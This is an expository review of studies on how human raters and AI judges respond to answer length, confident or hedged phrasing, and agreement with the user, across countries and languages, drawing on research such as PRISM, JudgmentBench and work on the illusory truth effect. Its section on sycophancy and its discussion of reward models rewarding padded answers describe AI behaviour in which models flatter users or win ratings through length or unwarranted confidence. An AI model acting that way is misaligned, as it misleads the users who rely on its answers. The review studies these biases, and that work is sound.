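*Judging the Judges* (2026) uses two sets of answer pairs to separate a preference for length from a preference for quality. In the first set, the longer answer elaborates on the shorter one without adding facts. In the second, the researchers cut the shorter answer off, so the longer one is more complete. A judge that chooses only by length will pick the longer answer in both sets, while one that chooses only by quality will pick it only in the second. Three AI judges leaned towards the padded answers in the first set and picked the complete answer in 88% to 100% of pairs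 in the second, which suggests that both length and quality affected their choices. The same test would work with human raters.

### Reversing which answer is longer

*JudgmentBench* is the most direct test of length with human experts. In it, 51 practising lawyers with a median of ten years' experience compared answers to 30 tasks from commercial legal practice, such as drafting counterarguments to a brief or advising a client about the restrictions that apply before a deal closes. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the answers at three quality levels, "excellent", "good" and "intermediate", following instructions that asked for more or less depth, precision, completeness, clarity, judgment and nuance.

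The lawyers picked the better answer in 66.9% of 1,530 comparisons. The better answer was almost always the longer one, so this result could reflect skill at judging legal work, a preference for longer answers, or both.

For the follow-up, the researchers kept each excellent answer and replaced the weaker one. The same model wrote the replacement under the same quality instructions, but with a target length as far above the excellent answer's length as the old answer had been below it. If the excellent answer had 1,000 words and the weaker one 700, the replacement would have about 1,300. Twelve of the lawyers came back and made 300 of these comparisons. They had preferred the excellent answer in 70.3% of the original pairs, but preferred it in only 43.7% of the new ones.

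*JudgmentBench* splits the original advantage into a part that goes with length, $L$, and a part that does not, $Q$:

$$p_{\text{before}} = 0.5 + Q + L, \qquad p_{\text{after}} = 0.5 + Q - L$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives $L = (0.703 - 0.437)/2$, or 13.3 percentage points. Adding them gives $Q = 7.0$ points. Length therefore accounts for about 66% of the 20.3 points by which the lawyers' preference for the excellent answer was above chance. Under this model, the lawyers would have preferred the excellent answer 57% of the time if the answers had been equally long. With only twelve lawyers, these estimates are rough, and the 95% interval for length's share runs from about 44% to 94%.

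As the paper acknowledges, this split does not isolate a length bias, because the replacements may differ from the old answers in quality as well as length. A model that has to write 1,300 words instead of 700 will probably add something worthwhile, even if its instructions call for mediocre work. Some lawyers would then have been right to change their minds, and the calculation could overstate how much length attracted them. If the extra words were mostly filler that made the replacements worse, some lawyers will have rejected them for that reason, and the calculation understates the effect of length.

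Another result in the paper gives some support to a rule of thumb. In the original comparisons, the lawyers' success did not depend reliably on how much longer the better answer was. They picked it in 64.0% of pairs in the quarter with the smallest length gaps, 70.7% in the third quarter and 65.7% in the quarter with the largest gaps. As the researchers point out, this fits raters who respond more to which answer is longer than to how much longer it is. The lawyers also worked quickly, spending a median of 1.9 minutes on a comparison, and in half of the pairs the answers differed by about 600 words or more.

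Raters may use length as a sign of content when checking the content would take effort, and stop doing so when they can see that the extra words add nothing. This would explain why the lawyers shifted towards longer answers while the crowdworkers in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* disliked padding. If so, raters don't value length for its own sake but can still be misled by it, and developers can expect the problem to be worst for long, specialised answers that few people have time to read in full.

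### Longer explanations and misplaced confidence

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested whether reading the extra text in an explanation makes people better at telling right answers from wrong ones, as it should if that text is useful for judging an answer.

In the experiments on length, 179 Americans each saw 40 questions with an AI model's answers, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. Some questions were multiple-choice problems from academic and professional subjects, and others were trivia. The explanations came in three lengths. The shortest gave only the answer and how sure the model was, in about nine words. The middle ones had a median of 24 to 34 words, depending on the model, and the longest had a median of 64 to 115. At each length, the researchers varied whether the model said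 it was sure, somewhat sure or not sure.

People were most confident in answers with long explanations, less confident in answers with short ones, and least confident in answers with none. The Bayes factor for long versus short explanations was 25, meaning the data were 25 times as likely if length affected confidence as if it did not.

Longer explanations made people surer of an answer but no better at judging whether it was right. Steyvers and colleagues measured this ability as the probability that a person rates a randomly chosen correct answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. It was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for answers with no explanation, and the data favoured no difference by about four to one.

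This is stronger evidence of bias than a vote for a longer answer, because nobody wants to be more confident in a wrong answer. The result measures belief rather than preference, but raters trying to choose the more accurate of two answers will presumably choose the one they believe. The participants mostly lacked expertise in the subjects, and the researchers told them not to look anything up for the trivia questions. The result may not hold for experts, who could find flaws in the reasoning of a long explanation that a nine-word answer would not reveal.

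*Style Over Substance* (2025) reports that answers with factual errors scored better than answers that were too short. This is worrying for anyone who wants accurate models, although an answer that is too short may leave out something the reader needs.

### When people want a long answer

The case against treating length as a bias is that longer answers win mainly because they carry more information. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes a 2024 analysis that found this by splitting answers' success with AI judges into a part that depends on length and a part that does not.

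The best evidence on this point from human votes is in *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024). The study used GPT-4-Turbo to score answers from Chatbot Arena on most of 29 properties, then used people's votes to estimate how much each property raised an answer's chance of winning when the others were equal. Length and richness of information were separate properties. Length was the property people valued most in casual conversation, and it was among the top three in requests for advice and questions about knowledge, but not in creative writing or everyday tasks.

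This may show that people like length even when it adds no information, but the measure of information was coarse. GPT-4-Turbo scored richness of information from 0 to 3, and two answers with the same score can still differ in how much they contain. The variation between types of request also looks like taste. Someone who asks for advice about a difficult decision may well want more than a paragraph. In the PRISM ratings, people who asked for brevity gave length less weight.

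If the right length depends on the request, a single correction will be wrong for many requests. Suppose a longer answer deserves 0.4 points more when someone asks for advice and nothing extra when someone asks a yes-or-no question. A developer who subtracts the average, 0.2, from every longer answer will undervalue good advice and still overvalue long-winded replies to simple questions. The corrected scores will also agree less with raters on the requests where raters had good reason to want more. In a dataset of human preferences published by Anthropic, Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, found that features such as length had weak effects individually but interacted to influence what reward models learned.

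*One Bias After Another* (2026) shows what can happen when developers remove the length signal from reward models. The researchers tested five models on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to mathematics problems. When the correct solution was the verbose one, removing the signal cut one model's accuracy from 83.7% to 46.6%. Before the removal, however, the same model had been right only 49.5% of the time when the correct solution was concise. It had probably been picking the longer solution without judging the mathematics well, and it lost accuracy only where favoring length happened to give the right result.

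Three of the other four models improved clearly on the verbose solutions, one of them from 56.2% to 75.5%. Before the change, that model had scored 81.2% when the correct solution was concise, which suggests it had been penalising long solutions. A developer who assumes that every reward model favours length could therefore adjust some of them in the wrong direction.

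## Do the biases hold across countries, languages and individuals?

Most of the raters described so far were English speakers, many of them in the United States or the United Kingdom. The evidence that raters elsewhere share their biases is fairly good for length and thinner for confident phrasing. The preference for answers that agree with the rater is different, because people with opposite opinions prefer opposite answers.

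### Length and people from 75 countries

PRISM is the best starting point because its raters come from so many places. All 1,500 signed up through Prolific, the recruitment website that Hosking and colleagues also used. According to *PRISM-X*, a follow-up experiment (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 600 of them formed samples matched to the British and American populations by age, gender and ethnicity, and the rest came from 33 country-specific studies. Each participant typed a prompt, read answers from up to four models, and rated each answer on a sliding scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a number from 1 to 100.

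Chen and colleagues analysed 29,347 of these answers. The 1,396 people who rated them were born in 75 countries and lived in 35. The analysis fits this model to the ratings:

$$s = \alpha_c + \sum_k \beta_k x_k + \mu_m + \pi_p + \varepsilon$$

Here $\alpha_c$ is a constant for each conversation, $x_k$ is the amount of text feature $k$ in the answer, $\mu_m$ is a constant for the language model that wrote it, and $\pi_p$ is a constant for its position on the screen. Because each conversation has its own constant, the statistical model only compares answers that one person rated for one prompt, so a generous rater or an easy question can't produce a false effect of length. A language model that is both good and wordy can't produce one either, because $\mu_m$ accounts for its overall quality.

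An answer that was one standard deviation longer scored 5.56 points higher, the largest association among the twelve features. Relevance to the prompt came next at 3.69 points. Lists and headings were associated with scores 1.93 points higher, and the language of refusals and AI disclaimers with scores 2.14 points lower. Cautionary phrases made almost no difference. Scores within a typical conversation ranged over 52 points, so length shifts ratings noticeably but doesn't determine most of them. In later turns, where participants compared two answers from the same model, the association with length was smaller but still clearly positive, at 1.84 points.

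After each conversation, participants rated their favourite opening answer on several qualities, including how "factual and informative" it was, and longer answers tended to score higher on this. Of the twelve features, length had the strongest association with this rating, and the density of names and numbers had almost none. The same participants had put factuality near the top of their priorities. They may have taken length as a sign of accuracy, but the association was weak, and the question combined two qualities. A longer answer can easily be more informative without being more factual.

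The analysis is observational, so it can't show that lengthening an answer would raise its rating. The models date from 2023, and the organisers had told them to stay under 50 words, though the median answer had 57. At that length, an extra sentence is more likely to add something useful than in an 800-word answer. The weight on length also grew with the length of the prompt and was 1.68 points higher in conversations about controversial topics, where a reader may reasonably want more than one side. The averages combine all raters, so they could hide a country where people prefer short answers.

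The preference for longer answers was still there two years later. In September 2025, Kirk and colleagues brought back 530 of the PRISM participants, from 52 countries, and had them compare four versions of Meta's Llama 3.1. Each extra 100 characters in an opening answer, or roughly 17 words, was associated with 1.57 times the odds of being chosen. Among four otherwise equal answers, that would raise one answer's chance from 25% to about 34%. The share of participants using a language model daily had meanwhile risen from 5.3% to 32.3%, so experience with AI does not seem to remove the preference.

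### How many people reward length?

A positive average could come from a minority who love long answers while everybody else is indifferent. Replacing that minority would then solve the problem. Chen and colleagues estimated how much the weight on length varies from person to person, after adjusting for how widely each person spreads their ratings. The average weight was 0.23 and the standard deviation between people was 0.17. If the weights follow a normal distribution, the share of people with a positive weight is

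$$P(w > 0) = \Phi\left(\frac{0.23}{0.17}\right) = \Phi(1.35) \approx 0.91$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. About 91% of people would reward length, and about 9% would penalise it. This is a calculation from the paper's figures, not a result that Chen and colleagues report.

The estimate of 0.17 depends on statistical assumptions. A less precise method that needs fewer of them gave a 95% interval for the variance between people of −10.2 to 19.9 squared rating points. A variance can't be negative, so the data are compatible with no stable differences between people. The top of the interval corresponds to a standard deviation of about 4.5 points, against an average weight of 5.56, and would put the share who reward length at about 89%. The normal distribution is a bigger assumption, because neither calculation would reveal a small cluster of people who strongly dislike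 long answers.

The 91% refers to people's usual tendencies. For most features, the weights varied at least as much between one person's conversations as between people. If length followed the same pattern, with a standard deviation of 0.17 both between people and between one person's conversations, people would reward length in about 83% of conversations.

People who don't reward length would be hard to identify and recruit. When Chen and colleagues estimated each participant's feature weights from two random halves of their conversations, the two estimates had an average correlation of only 0.02, because a median of six conversations is too few for reliable estimates. Personal information did not help either. A model without it correctly predicted which of two answers a participant would rate higher in 65.8% of pairs, and adding demographics and experience with AI lowered this by 0.55 percentage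 points. One unexpected clue was that people who found it more important for an AI to reflect their values gave length somewhat less weight.

The follow-up experiment also suggests that much of what people reward is shared. Kirk and colleagues trained one version of the model on everyone's PRISM ratings and another that also adapted to each individual. Participants chose the individually adapted version in 31.8% of trials, the pooled version in 28.5%, the original model in 22.0%, and a fourth version, which received a written profile of the participant, in 17.7%. Most of the improvement therefore came from learning what people in general had liked. Length accounted for some of it, since both trained versions wrote opening answers of about 355 characters, compared with 306 for the original. When the analysis adjusted for length, the pooled version's advantage shrank considerably, but the individually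 adapted version kept a significant lead over the original.

### Length in seven languages

PRISM's raters came from many countries, but only 1% of its comparisons are in a language other than English, according to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026). For *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) collected judgments in seven languages from annotators with native or near-native proficiency. The annotators compared pairs of answers on overall quality, truthfulness and three other criteria, and wrote a reason each time. The table shows how often they favoured the longer answer. A tie counts as half, so 50% means no preference.

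| Language | Pairs | Longer answer better overall | Longer answer more truthful |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,242 | 60.9% | 50.1% |
| French | 103 | 78.0% | 47.7% |
| Hindi | 200 | 86.7% | 72.3% |
| Norwegian | 174 | 58.3% | 49.7% |
| Spanish | 86 | 58.4% | 50.6% |
| Urdu | 200 | 68.5% | 68.3% |
| Yoruba | 200 | 63.9% | 61.6% |

The longer answer did better overall in every language, as one would expect of a shared preference. More encouragingly, annotators in English, French, Norwegian and Spanish did not judge longer answers to be more truthful. They had been told to check facts when needed and spent an average of 12 minutes on each pair, far longer than most raters in earlier experiments. But they also called most pairs a tie on truthfulness (98.8% in Spanish), so there were few cases in which length could have misled them.

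The high percentages in Hindi may reflect differences between the models more than the preferences of Hindi speakers. GPT-4o-mini wrote an average of 298 words in Hindi, while a small Mistral model wrote 120. If GPT-4o-mini also writes better Hindi, its longer answers will win because of their quality. Weaker models may also make more mistakes in Hindi, Urdu and Yoruba, which could explain why longer answers seemed more truthful in those languages. Fifteen annotators covered all seven languages, with one person judging each pair, so the differences between rows could also reflect the tastes of a few individuals. Mikhailov and colleagues warn against attributing these differences to language alone.

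### Confident phrasing in four languages

For assertiveness, the closest thing to an international test is an experiment on whether people will use an answer without checking it. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) studied epistemic markers, which are phrases that signal certainty (strengtheners, such as "it's definitely") or doubt (weakeners, such as "it might be").

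The researchers recruited 45 people who spoke English and French, 45 who spoke English and German, and 45 who spoke English and Japanese. Each person saw 30 hard geography questions in English and 30 in their other language. Below each question, they saw the beginning of an AI's reply, such as "It is most likely", but not the answer. They then chose between using the AI's response and looking up the answer later, and could base this choice only on the phrasing and their own knowledge.

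At least among these bilinguals, people relied on strengtheners more than on weaker phrases in all four languages, but the size of the effect varied. The table shows reliance on strengtheners alongside the error rates of two models when they used strengtheners in a separate multiple-choice test.

| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People relied on the answer | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |
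| GPT-4o was wrong | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
| Llama 3.1 8B was wrong | 38% | 63% | 77% | 70% |

French may look more sceptical than English in the top row only because the French group was more cautious in both languages. The English figure is an average over all three groups of bilinguals, and in the direct comparison, French speakers treated markers in French much as they did in English. The Japanese speakers, however, relied more on every kind of marker in Japanese than they did in English, including the weak ones. Each figure also depends on only five strengtheners, so a different choice of phrases could have changed it.

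### Why Japanese hedges protected readers less

GPT-4o hedged much more in Japanese, where 59% of its markers were weakeners, than in English, where about 4% were. This protected Japanese readers less than might be expected, because they discounted the hedges. Rathi and colleagues attribute the discounting to linguistic convention. Japanese speakers commonly use phrases like "I think" even when they have little doubt, so a hedge is a weaker sign of doubt.

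In a made-up example, a speaker knows the answer to 70% of questions. In one language, people hedge on 20% of the answers they know and 80% of those they don't. Someone who hears a hedge there should conclude that the speaker knows the answer with probability 0.14 / (0.14 + 0.24), or about 37%. In another language, people hedge on 70% of the answers they know and 90% of those they don't, so the probability after a hedge is 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.27), or about 64%. A listener in the second language would be right to take a hedge less seriously. A developer who translated English hedges word for word would be wrong to assume that they still work as warnings.

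Speakers of different languages also interpret phrases that express confidence differently. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, asked native speakers of seven languages to give lower and upper bounds for how likely an AI seemed to think its answer was correct. Japanese speakers gave lower values to phrases meant to express high certainty, and Italian and Hindi speakers gave higher values to phrases meant to express low certainty. The differences were smallest for phrases expressing moderate certainty.

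Japanese readers heard less certainty in strong phrases in one study but relied on them more in the other. These results are compatible because the studies asked different questions, and a reader can think that an AI sounds only fairly sure and still decide to use its answer. Terranova and colleagues had only seven to ten annotators per language. GPT-5 mini also wrote the phrases separately for each language, so some of the differences may come from the phrases rather than the readers. Their study can't show that everyone ranks strong phrases above weak ones, because they excluded annotators whose values for clearly strong or clearly weak phrases were too far from what they expected.

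Most AI answers contain no marker of certainty or doubt. Rathi and colleagues note that in earlier work people relied on plain answers, such as "The answer is…", even more than on emphatic ones. This may be because "definitely" reminds readers that doubt was possible. So removing emphatic words from a model's answers, without adding any expressions of doubt, may not make readers more careful.

### When is reliance a mistake?

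"Overrely" is a strong word for what Rathi and colleagues measured, because GPT-4o's emphatic answers were right 84% to 89% of the time and people relied on such phrases only 55% to 79% of the time.

Whether accepting an answer is a mistake depends on the stakes. If an emphatic answer has a 15% chance of being wrong, using it unchecked makes sense as long as the harm from an error would be less than 1/0.15, or about 6.7, times the trouble of looking the answer up. That is probably true for the capital of Kiribati in a trivia game, but not for the dose of a medicine. In Japanese, 70% of Llama 3.1 8B's emphatic answers were wrong, so the harm from an error would have to be less than 1.4 times the trouble of a search, and relying on the model would rarely be sensible.

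Rathi and colleagues multiply the error rate by the reliance rate to get what they call overreliance risk, the chance that an emphatic answer is wrong and a person uses it anyway. For GPT-4o this is 7% in English and 12% in Japanese, and for Llama 3.1 8B it is 25% and 55%. These estimates are useful, but they combine reliance on geography questions with error rates from a different test. Participants also could not know which model they were dealing with or how often it was right.

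People also trusted emphatic phrases more than hedged ones, and this is better evidence of bias. In the two Llama models tested, emphatic answers were about as accurate as hedged ones, so the extra trust would have gained people nothing. GPT-4o was slightly more accurate when its answers were emphatic, which justifies some extra trust. How well assertiveness indicates accuracy therefore depends on the model, and a reader who sees only the phrasing can't tell whether it is misleading.

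### Differences in taste within countries

The largest dataset built to study how people disagree about AI answers suggests that much of the disagreement is between people in the same country. Zhang and colleagues first surveyed 15,000 people, with nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants read everyday requests, such as one for travel recommendations, and chose among four answers. The researchers had written or selected three of the answers to express different values. One might lean towards religion and tradition, another towards secular reasoning, and a third might strike a balance.

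In all five countries, preferences centred on balanced answers but spread widely in every direction. For example, when someone tells a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss, one person would want the reply to offer words of comfort about faith and another would want secular advice. These are differences in taste rather than bias, and a nationally representative American panel would already contain many of them.

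The 21 models that Zhang and colleagues tested were much more alike. Their English answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and matched the preferences of only 41% of people. When the researchers drew four answers from the same model, 60% to 80% of the sets had no answer that leaned towards tradition, or none that leaned towards economic and physical security.

This affects how to read the evidence that raters everywhere favour length. If all the answers express the same values, raters who want different ones can choose only on what still varies, which may be length or layout, and will look more alike than they are. PRISM drew on 21 models, but Zhang and colleagues found that its answers still did not vary enough for standard training methods to learn these differences in values. Raters in PRISM did favour length, but it might have mattered less to them if the answers had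 also differed in something they cared about more.

To get round the problem, the researchers asked a model to write several answers at once that "represent diverse values", and used this method to build a dataset called Community Alignment. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators from the same five countries, and 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English. For each of 2,582 prompts, at least ten annotators rated the same answers, so other researchers can see how much people disagree about them. Most preference datasets have only one rater per prompt, which makes it impossible to tell an unusual rater from an unusual answer.

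### A liking for agreement

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them when it should not. Raters encourage it if they give higher scores to answers that confirm their own views. Unlike a preference for length, this bias can favor different answers for different raters, because whether an answer confirms a rater's views depends on what those views are. If a panel rates an answer that defends a tax cut, for example, supporters of the cut may score it too high and opponents too low.

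A model can still learn to flatter both supporters and opponents, because it can give them different answers. When people write their own prompts, they reveal their opinions, and each group may reward the reply that takes its side. Both sets of ratings would then train the model to agree with whoever is asking. Whether a varied group of raters counteracts sycophancy therefore depends on whether they judge the same answers or rate their own conversations.

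In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues had another AI model, GPT-5.4, score the answers from 1 to 10 for excessive agreement, unwarranted flattery and avoidance of disagreement. Each extra point of sycophancy was associated with a participant rating 2.25 points higher out of 100, after adjusting for length and three other traits. The association with specific, tailored content was about twice as large. Sycophancy and helpful warmth may be hard for an AI grader to tell apart, but the result suggests that people from many countries give higher ratings to answers that agree with them.

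When many of the users in a dataset are right, however, raters will naturally favor answers that agree with them. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tried to allow for this by having an AI model judge both how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. They applied this to three sets of human preferences: Anthropic's HH-RLHF, in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful answer; votes from Chatbot Arena; and the Community Alignment data. The gap in the table is the percentage of comparisons in which the preferred answer agreed more with the user, minus the percentage in which it agreed less.

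| Dataset | Gap overall | Gap for valid factual claims | Gap for invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 points | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 points | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 points | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Raters showed a modest overall preference for agreement in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena and almost none in Community Alignment. Some of that difference arises because the answers were equally agreeable in 69.8% of Community Alignment comparisons. But even without ties, raters preferred the more agreeable answer in about 59% of comparisons in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and in about 52% in Community Alignment.

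The clearest sign of bias is the 23.4-point gap in Chatbot Arena for moral or interpersonal claims that the grader considered invalid. For example, a user might want to hear that they treated a friend fairly when they did not. In HH-RLHF, the gap was larger for valid factual claims than for invalid moral or interpersonal ones, which suggests that its raters did not simply want flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that preference data contain some pressure towards sycophancy, concentrated in particular kinds of claims and settings.

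Community Alignment differs from the other datasets not only in drawing on five countries but also in how researchers generated the answers, how they trained and paid annotators, and what they asked annotators to do, so its low figure shouldn't be attributed to the countries. Many of its prompts came from the researchers, and an answer that agrees with a stranger's claim doesn't flatter the annotator, whereas voters on Chatbot Arena are usually judging replies to their own questions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that representative groups of annotators may help capture preferences against inappropriate agreement, but nobody has varied the composition of the group while keeping the prompts and answers the same.

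### Age, education and politics

There is little evidence on whether these biases differ by age, education or politics, and most of it concerns trust in AI more generally. In the surveys that *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025) reviews, younger Americans trusted AI more than older ones did, and conservatives distrusted it more. These differences do not show that either group is easier to impress with length or confidence. Preference data record which of two answers a rater chooses, and a rater who takes ten points off every AI answer will still choose the same one.

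A more relevant measure is how much people rely on advice once they have it. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) found no relationship between this reliance and age (correlation 0.00), gender, education or employment. With about 180 people in the analysis, the study could have missed a correlation of up to roughly 0.15 in either direction, but a large difference between young and old is unlikely. Women were slightly more likely than men to ask for advice.

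The quality of the AI seems to matter more than who is using it. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026), an assistant that answered questions about videos began giving wrong answers without warning, and accuracy dropped to around 20% among people who had not watched the relevant part. The deceptive assistant had the strongest negative association with accuracy of any factor in the analysis. The paper also relates one pattern in its results to earlier findings that conservatives were less accurate at telling true from false headlines and political claims. Those findings don't show that a confident tone sways conservatives more than liberals.

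### The missing experiment on tone

Almost no experiments have repeated Hosking and colleagues' test of assertiveness in different cultures. Researchers would need to take answers with known errors, make them sound more or less sure in a way that is natural in each language, and see how many errors readers catch. Rathi and colleagues varied the phrasing in four languages, but they measured reliance without showing participants the answers.

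*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) reports cross-cultural experiments in which a more humanlike design reliably made people see an AI as more like a person. However, the same design choices that built trust in some populations could undermine it in others. The effect of tone could also depend on culture, so findings from one country may not hold in another. If readers in one country took bluntness as a sign of expertise while readers in another found it arrogant, bluntness would have opposite effects on how well the two groups detected errors.

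The samples are also less varied than the number of countries suggests. PRISM, Rathi and colleagues, and Terranova and colleagues all recruited participants through Prolific, where people do paid online tasks, often in English. PRISM's participants were disproportionately White, Western and English-speaking. Rathi and colleagues required advanced proficiency in two languages, which probably favoured educated people, and tested only languages with plenty of text for training models. They had to leave Mandarin out of the reliance experiment because the models produced so few weak markers in it. If people who speak only Japanese, Urdu or Yoruba respond to a confident tone differently from bilingual crowdworkers, these studies would have missed it.

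## Why would people in different places make the same mistake?

Researchers have tested these biases in only a few countries, so it helps to know what causes them. A bias that comes from something nearly everyone does should also appear in unstudied places, while one that comes from how a company pays its raters may shrink when the pay changes. There are three main explanations: people may find a statement truer when it is easy to take in, they may treat confidence as a sign of knowledge, or they may judge by tone because checking the facts takes too long.

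### Does ease of processing make a statement seem true?

Processing fluency is the ease with which a person takes in information. Most of the evidence that it affects belief comes from experiments on repetition. Participants read statements that few people could confirm or deny. Minutes to weeks later, they judge the truth of a mixture of old and new statements. They tend to rate the old ones as truer, even when those are false. This is called the illusory truth effect, and the usual explanation is that people process a repeated statement more easily and mistake that ease for evidence of truth.

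Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After correcting for the tendency of small studies to report large effects, they estimated that repetition raises truth ratings by 0.37 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from 0.30 to 0.44. The estimate for news headlines was 0.17.

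A rater usually reads an answer once, however, so it matters more whether a statement seems truer when it is easier to read. In *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements of the form "City A is in Country B". Some were in colours that stood out clearly against a white background, and others in colours that stood out less. The students judged the clearly visible statements true more often, but the difference was only about 0.13 standard deviations.

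Even this small effect may not be reliable. In *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, Aktepe and Heck (2025) ran two online studies modelled on a 2008 experiment that had found an effect of colour contrast. People read the high-contrast statements faster but did not judge them any truer. Aktepe and Heck then combined their results with the published ones and concluded that the effect may be less robust than researchers had thought.

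In *Truth is in the mind, but beauty is in the eye* (2020), Vogel, Silva and colleagues tested a conclusion they attribute to Alter and Oppenheimer (2009), that fluency influences judgments in the same way whatever produces it. They varied two kinds of fluency at once. Some statements paraphrased ones that participants had seen earlier, and some had high colour contrast. Participants judged either how true the statements were or how attractive they looked. Repeated content had more influence on judgments of truth, and contrast on judgments of appearance.

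A tidy layout is therefore unlikely to make a false claim in an AI answer seem much truer. Wording may have a larger effect, because it affects how easily a reader grasps the meaning. Vogel and colleagues cite an older finding that aphorisms seem truer when they rhyme. But a rhyming aphorism is very different from a well-written paragraph, and these experiments give only weak support to the idea that polished prose makes errors harder to notice.

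Repetition could still affect raters if several models make the same false claim, or if both answers in a pair do. The wording would not have to match, since Ye and colleagues found no significant difference between exact repetition and paraphrase. In *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* (Hassan and Barber, 2021), people saw trivia statements up to 27 times and rated statements as truer the more often they had seen them. Raters may be partly protected if they judge whether a claim is true when they first read it. Repetition raised later ratings by only 0.10 standard deviations among people who had done this, compared with 0.47 among people who had only read the statement.

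### Repetition outside Europe and North America

Almost all the articles that Ye and colleagues analysed came from Europe (49) or North America (47), and only one came from Asia. There was some reason to expect different results elsewhere, because people in many non-Western cultures tend to pay more attention to context and to the relationships between things, which might make them rely less on whether they have come across a claim before.

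Lin, Savio and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect*, tested 997 people in India and 1,184 in the Philippines. In the main comparison, participants rated how interesting 16 COVID-19 headlines were, and later rated the accuracy of those headlines and 32 new ones. The share of false headlines judged true was higher for repeated headlines than for new ones, by 4.4% in India and 7.0% in the Philippines. These are relative increases, so the shift is modest, but it is in the same direction as in Western samples.

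The same researchers also tested 199 professional content moderators, mostly Indian and Filipino, who review problematic posts for technology companies. Their work is similar to an AI rater's, but they still judged more of the repeated headlines true (48.5%) than the new ones (45.3%).

The truth effect also appears across some of the groups within a country that a diverse panel might include. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* found it among people who endorse climate science. In *A psychometrics of individual differences in the truth effect*, Zajdler and Schnuerch (2026) write that people are susceptible from early childhood to old age. Studies conflict on whether personality affects susceptibility, and Zajdler and Schnuerch think one reason is that many experiments measure each individual's effect too imprecisely.

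Schnuerch, Nadarevic and Rouder (2020) reanalysed eight datasets covering 1,105 people in *The truth revisited*. The great majority rated repeated statements as truer, but in five of the datasets a small minority reliably did the opposite, possibly because they treat repetition as a reason for suspicion.

### Confidence as a sign of knowledge

The confidence heuristic is the assumption that a more confident speaker knows more. Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, asked college students to evaluate two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chances that various stocks would rise. One adviser's estimates were moderate and matched the results reasonably well, while the other's were more extreme than the results justified. In all three experiments, the students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser. In the third, an adviser's confidence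 also influenced how many correct predictions the students thought that adviser had made.

The heuristic seems to apply more to the speaker's confidence than to the certainty of the advice. In 11 studies with 4,806 participants, reported in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, Gaertig and Simmons (2018) found that people rated confident advisers above those who said they were "not sure", but did not penalise advice that gave a range, a probability or the more likely of two outcomes. The one exception, according to Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*, was that people disliked it when a confident-seeming adviser added "probably". The preference for confident advisers could help explain the low scores for hesitant answers in Hosking and colleagues' experiment. An answer that confidently gave a range might have done better.

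In *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, five- and six-year-olds used confidence to judge who was credible, as adults did. It is less clear which adults rely on confidence most. Price and Stone's third experiment suggested that people who enjoy effortful thinking have a stronger preference for the overconfident adviser. But *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* reports that reflective thinkers see moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones. Both results may be right, because enjoying thought and questioning one's first impression are different traits. Still, a developer could not safely assume that more thoughtful raters would be less impressed by confidence.

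The evidence across cultures is weaker for this heuristic than for repetition. Price and Stone tested college students, as did most other well-known experiments on it. The reliance experiment in four languages gives some reason to expect a bias in the same direction elsewhere, but it tested reactions to short phrases rather than judgments about who knows more.

### Why the habits can be reasonable

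Trusting a confident speaker makes sense if people who know the answer usually sound surer. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 70% of the answers someone reads are right. The authors of right answers sound sure 80% of the time, and the authors of wrong answers sound sure 40% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a sure-sounding answer is right is

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{sure}) = \frac{0.7 \times 0.8}{0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.4} = \frac{0.56}{0.68} \approx 0.82$$

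The chance that an unsure-sounding answer is right is 0.14/0.32, or about 44%, so a reader who pays attention to tone will judge answers better than one who ignores it.

Now suppose the same person reads answers from a model that is also right 70% of the time but always sounds sure. Its tone provides no information, so the chance that an answer is right stays at 70%. If the person keeps the old habit, they will estimate that chance at 82% and overtrust the model by 12 percentage points.

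Repetition can be a useful sign of truth for a similar reason. Zajdler and Schnuerch point out that people usually meet a true claim more often than any one of its many false alternatives. For example, everyone who knows the capital of Australia says Canberra, but wrong answers may be split between Sydney and Melbourne. Someone who believes the answer they have heard most often will usually be right.

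If these patterns hold in most societies, people could learn the same habits independently. They would then make the same mistake with a language model if how its answers sounded no longer indicated whether they were true.

### When checking costs too much

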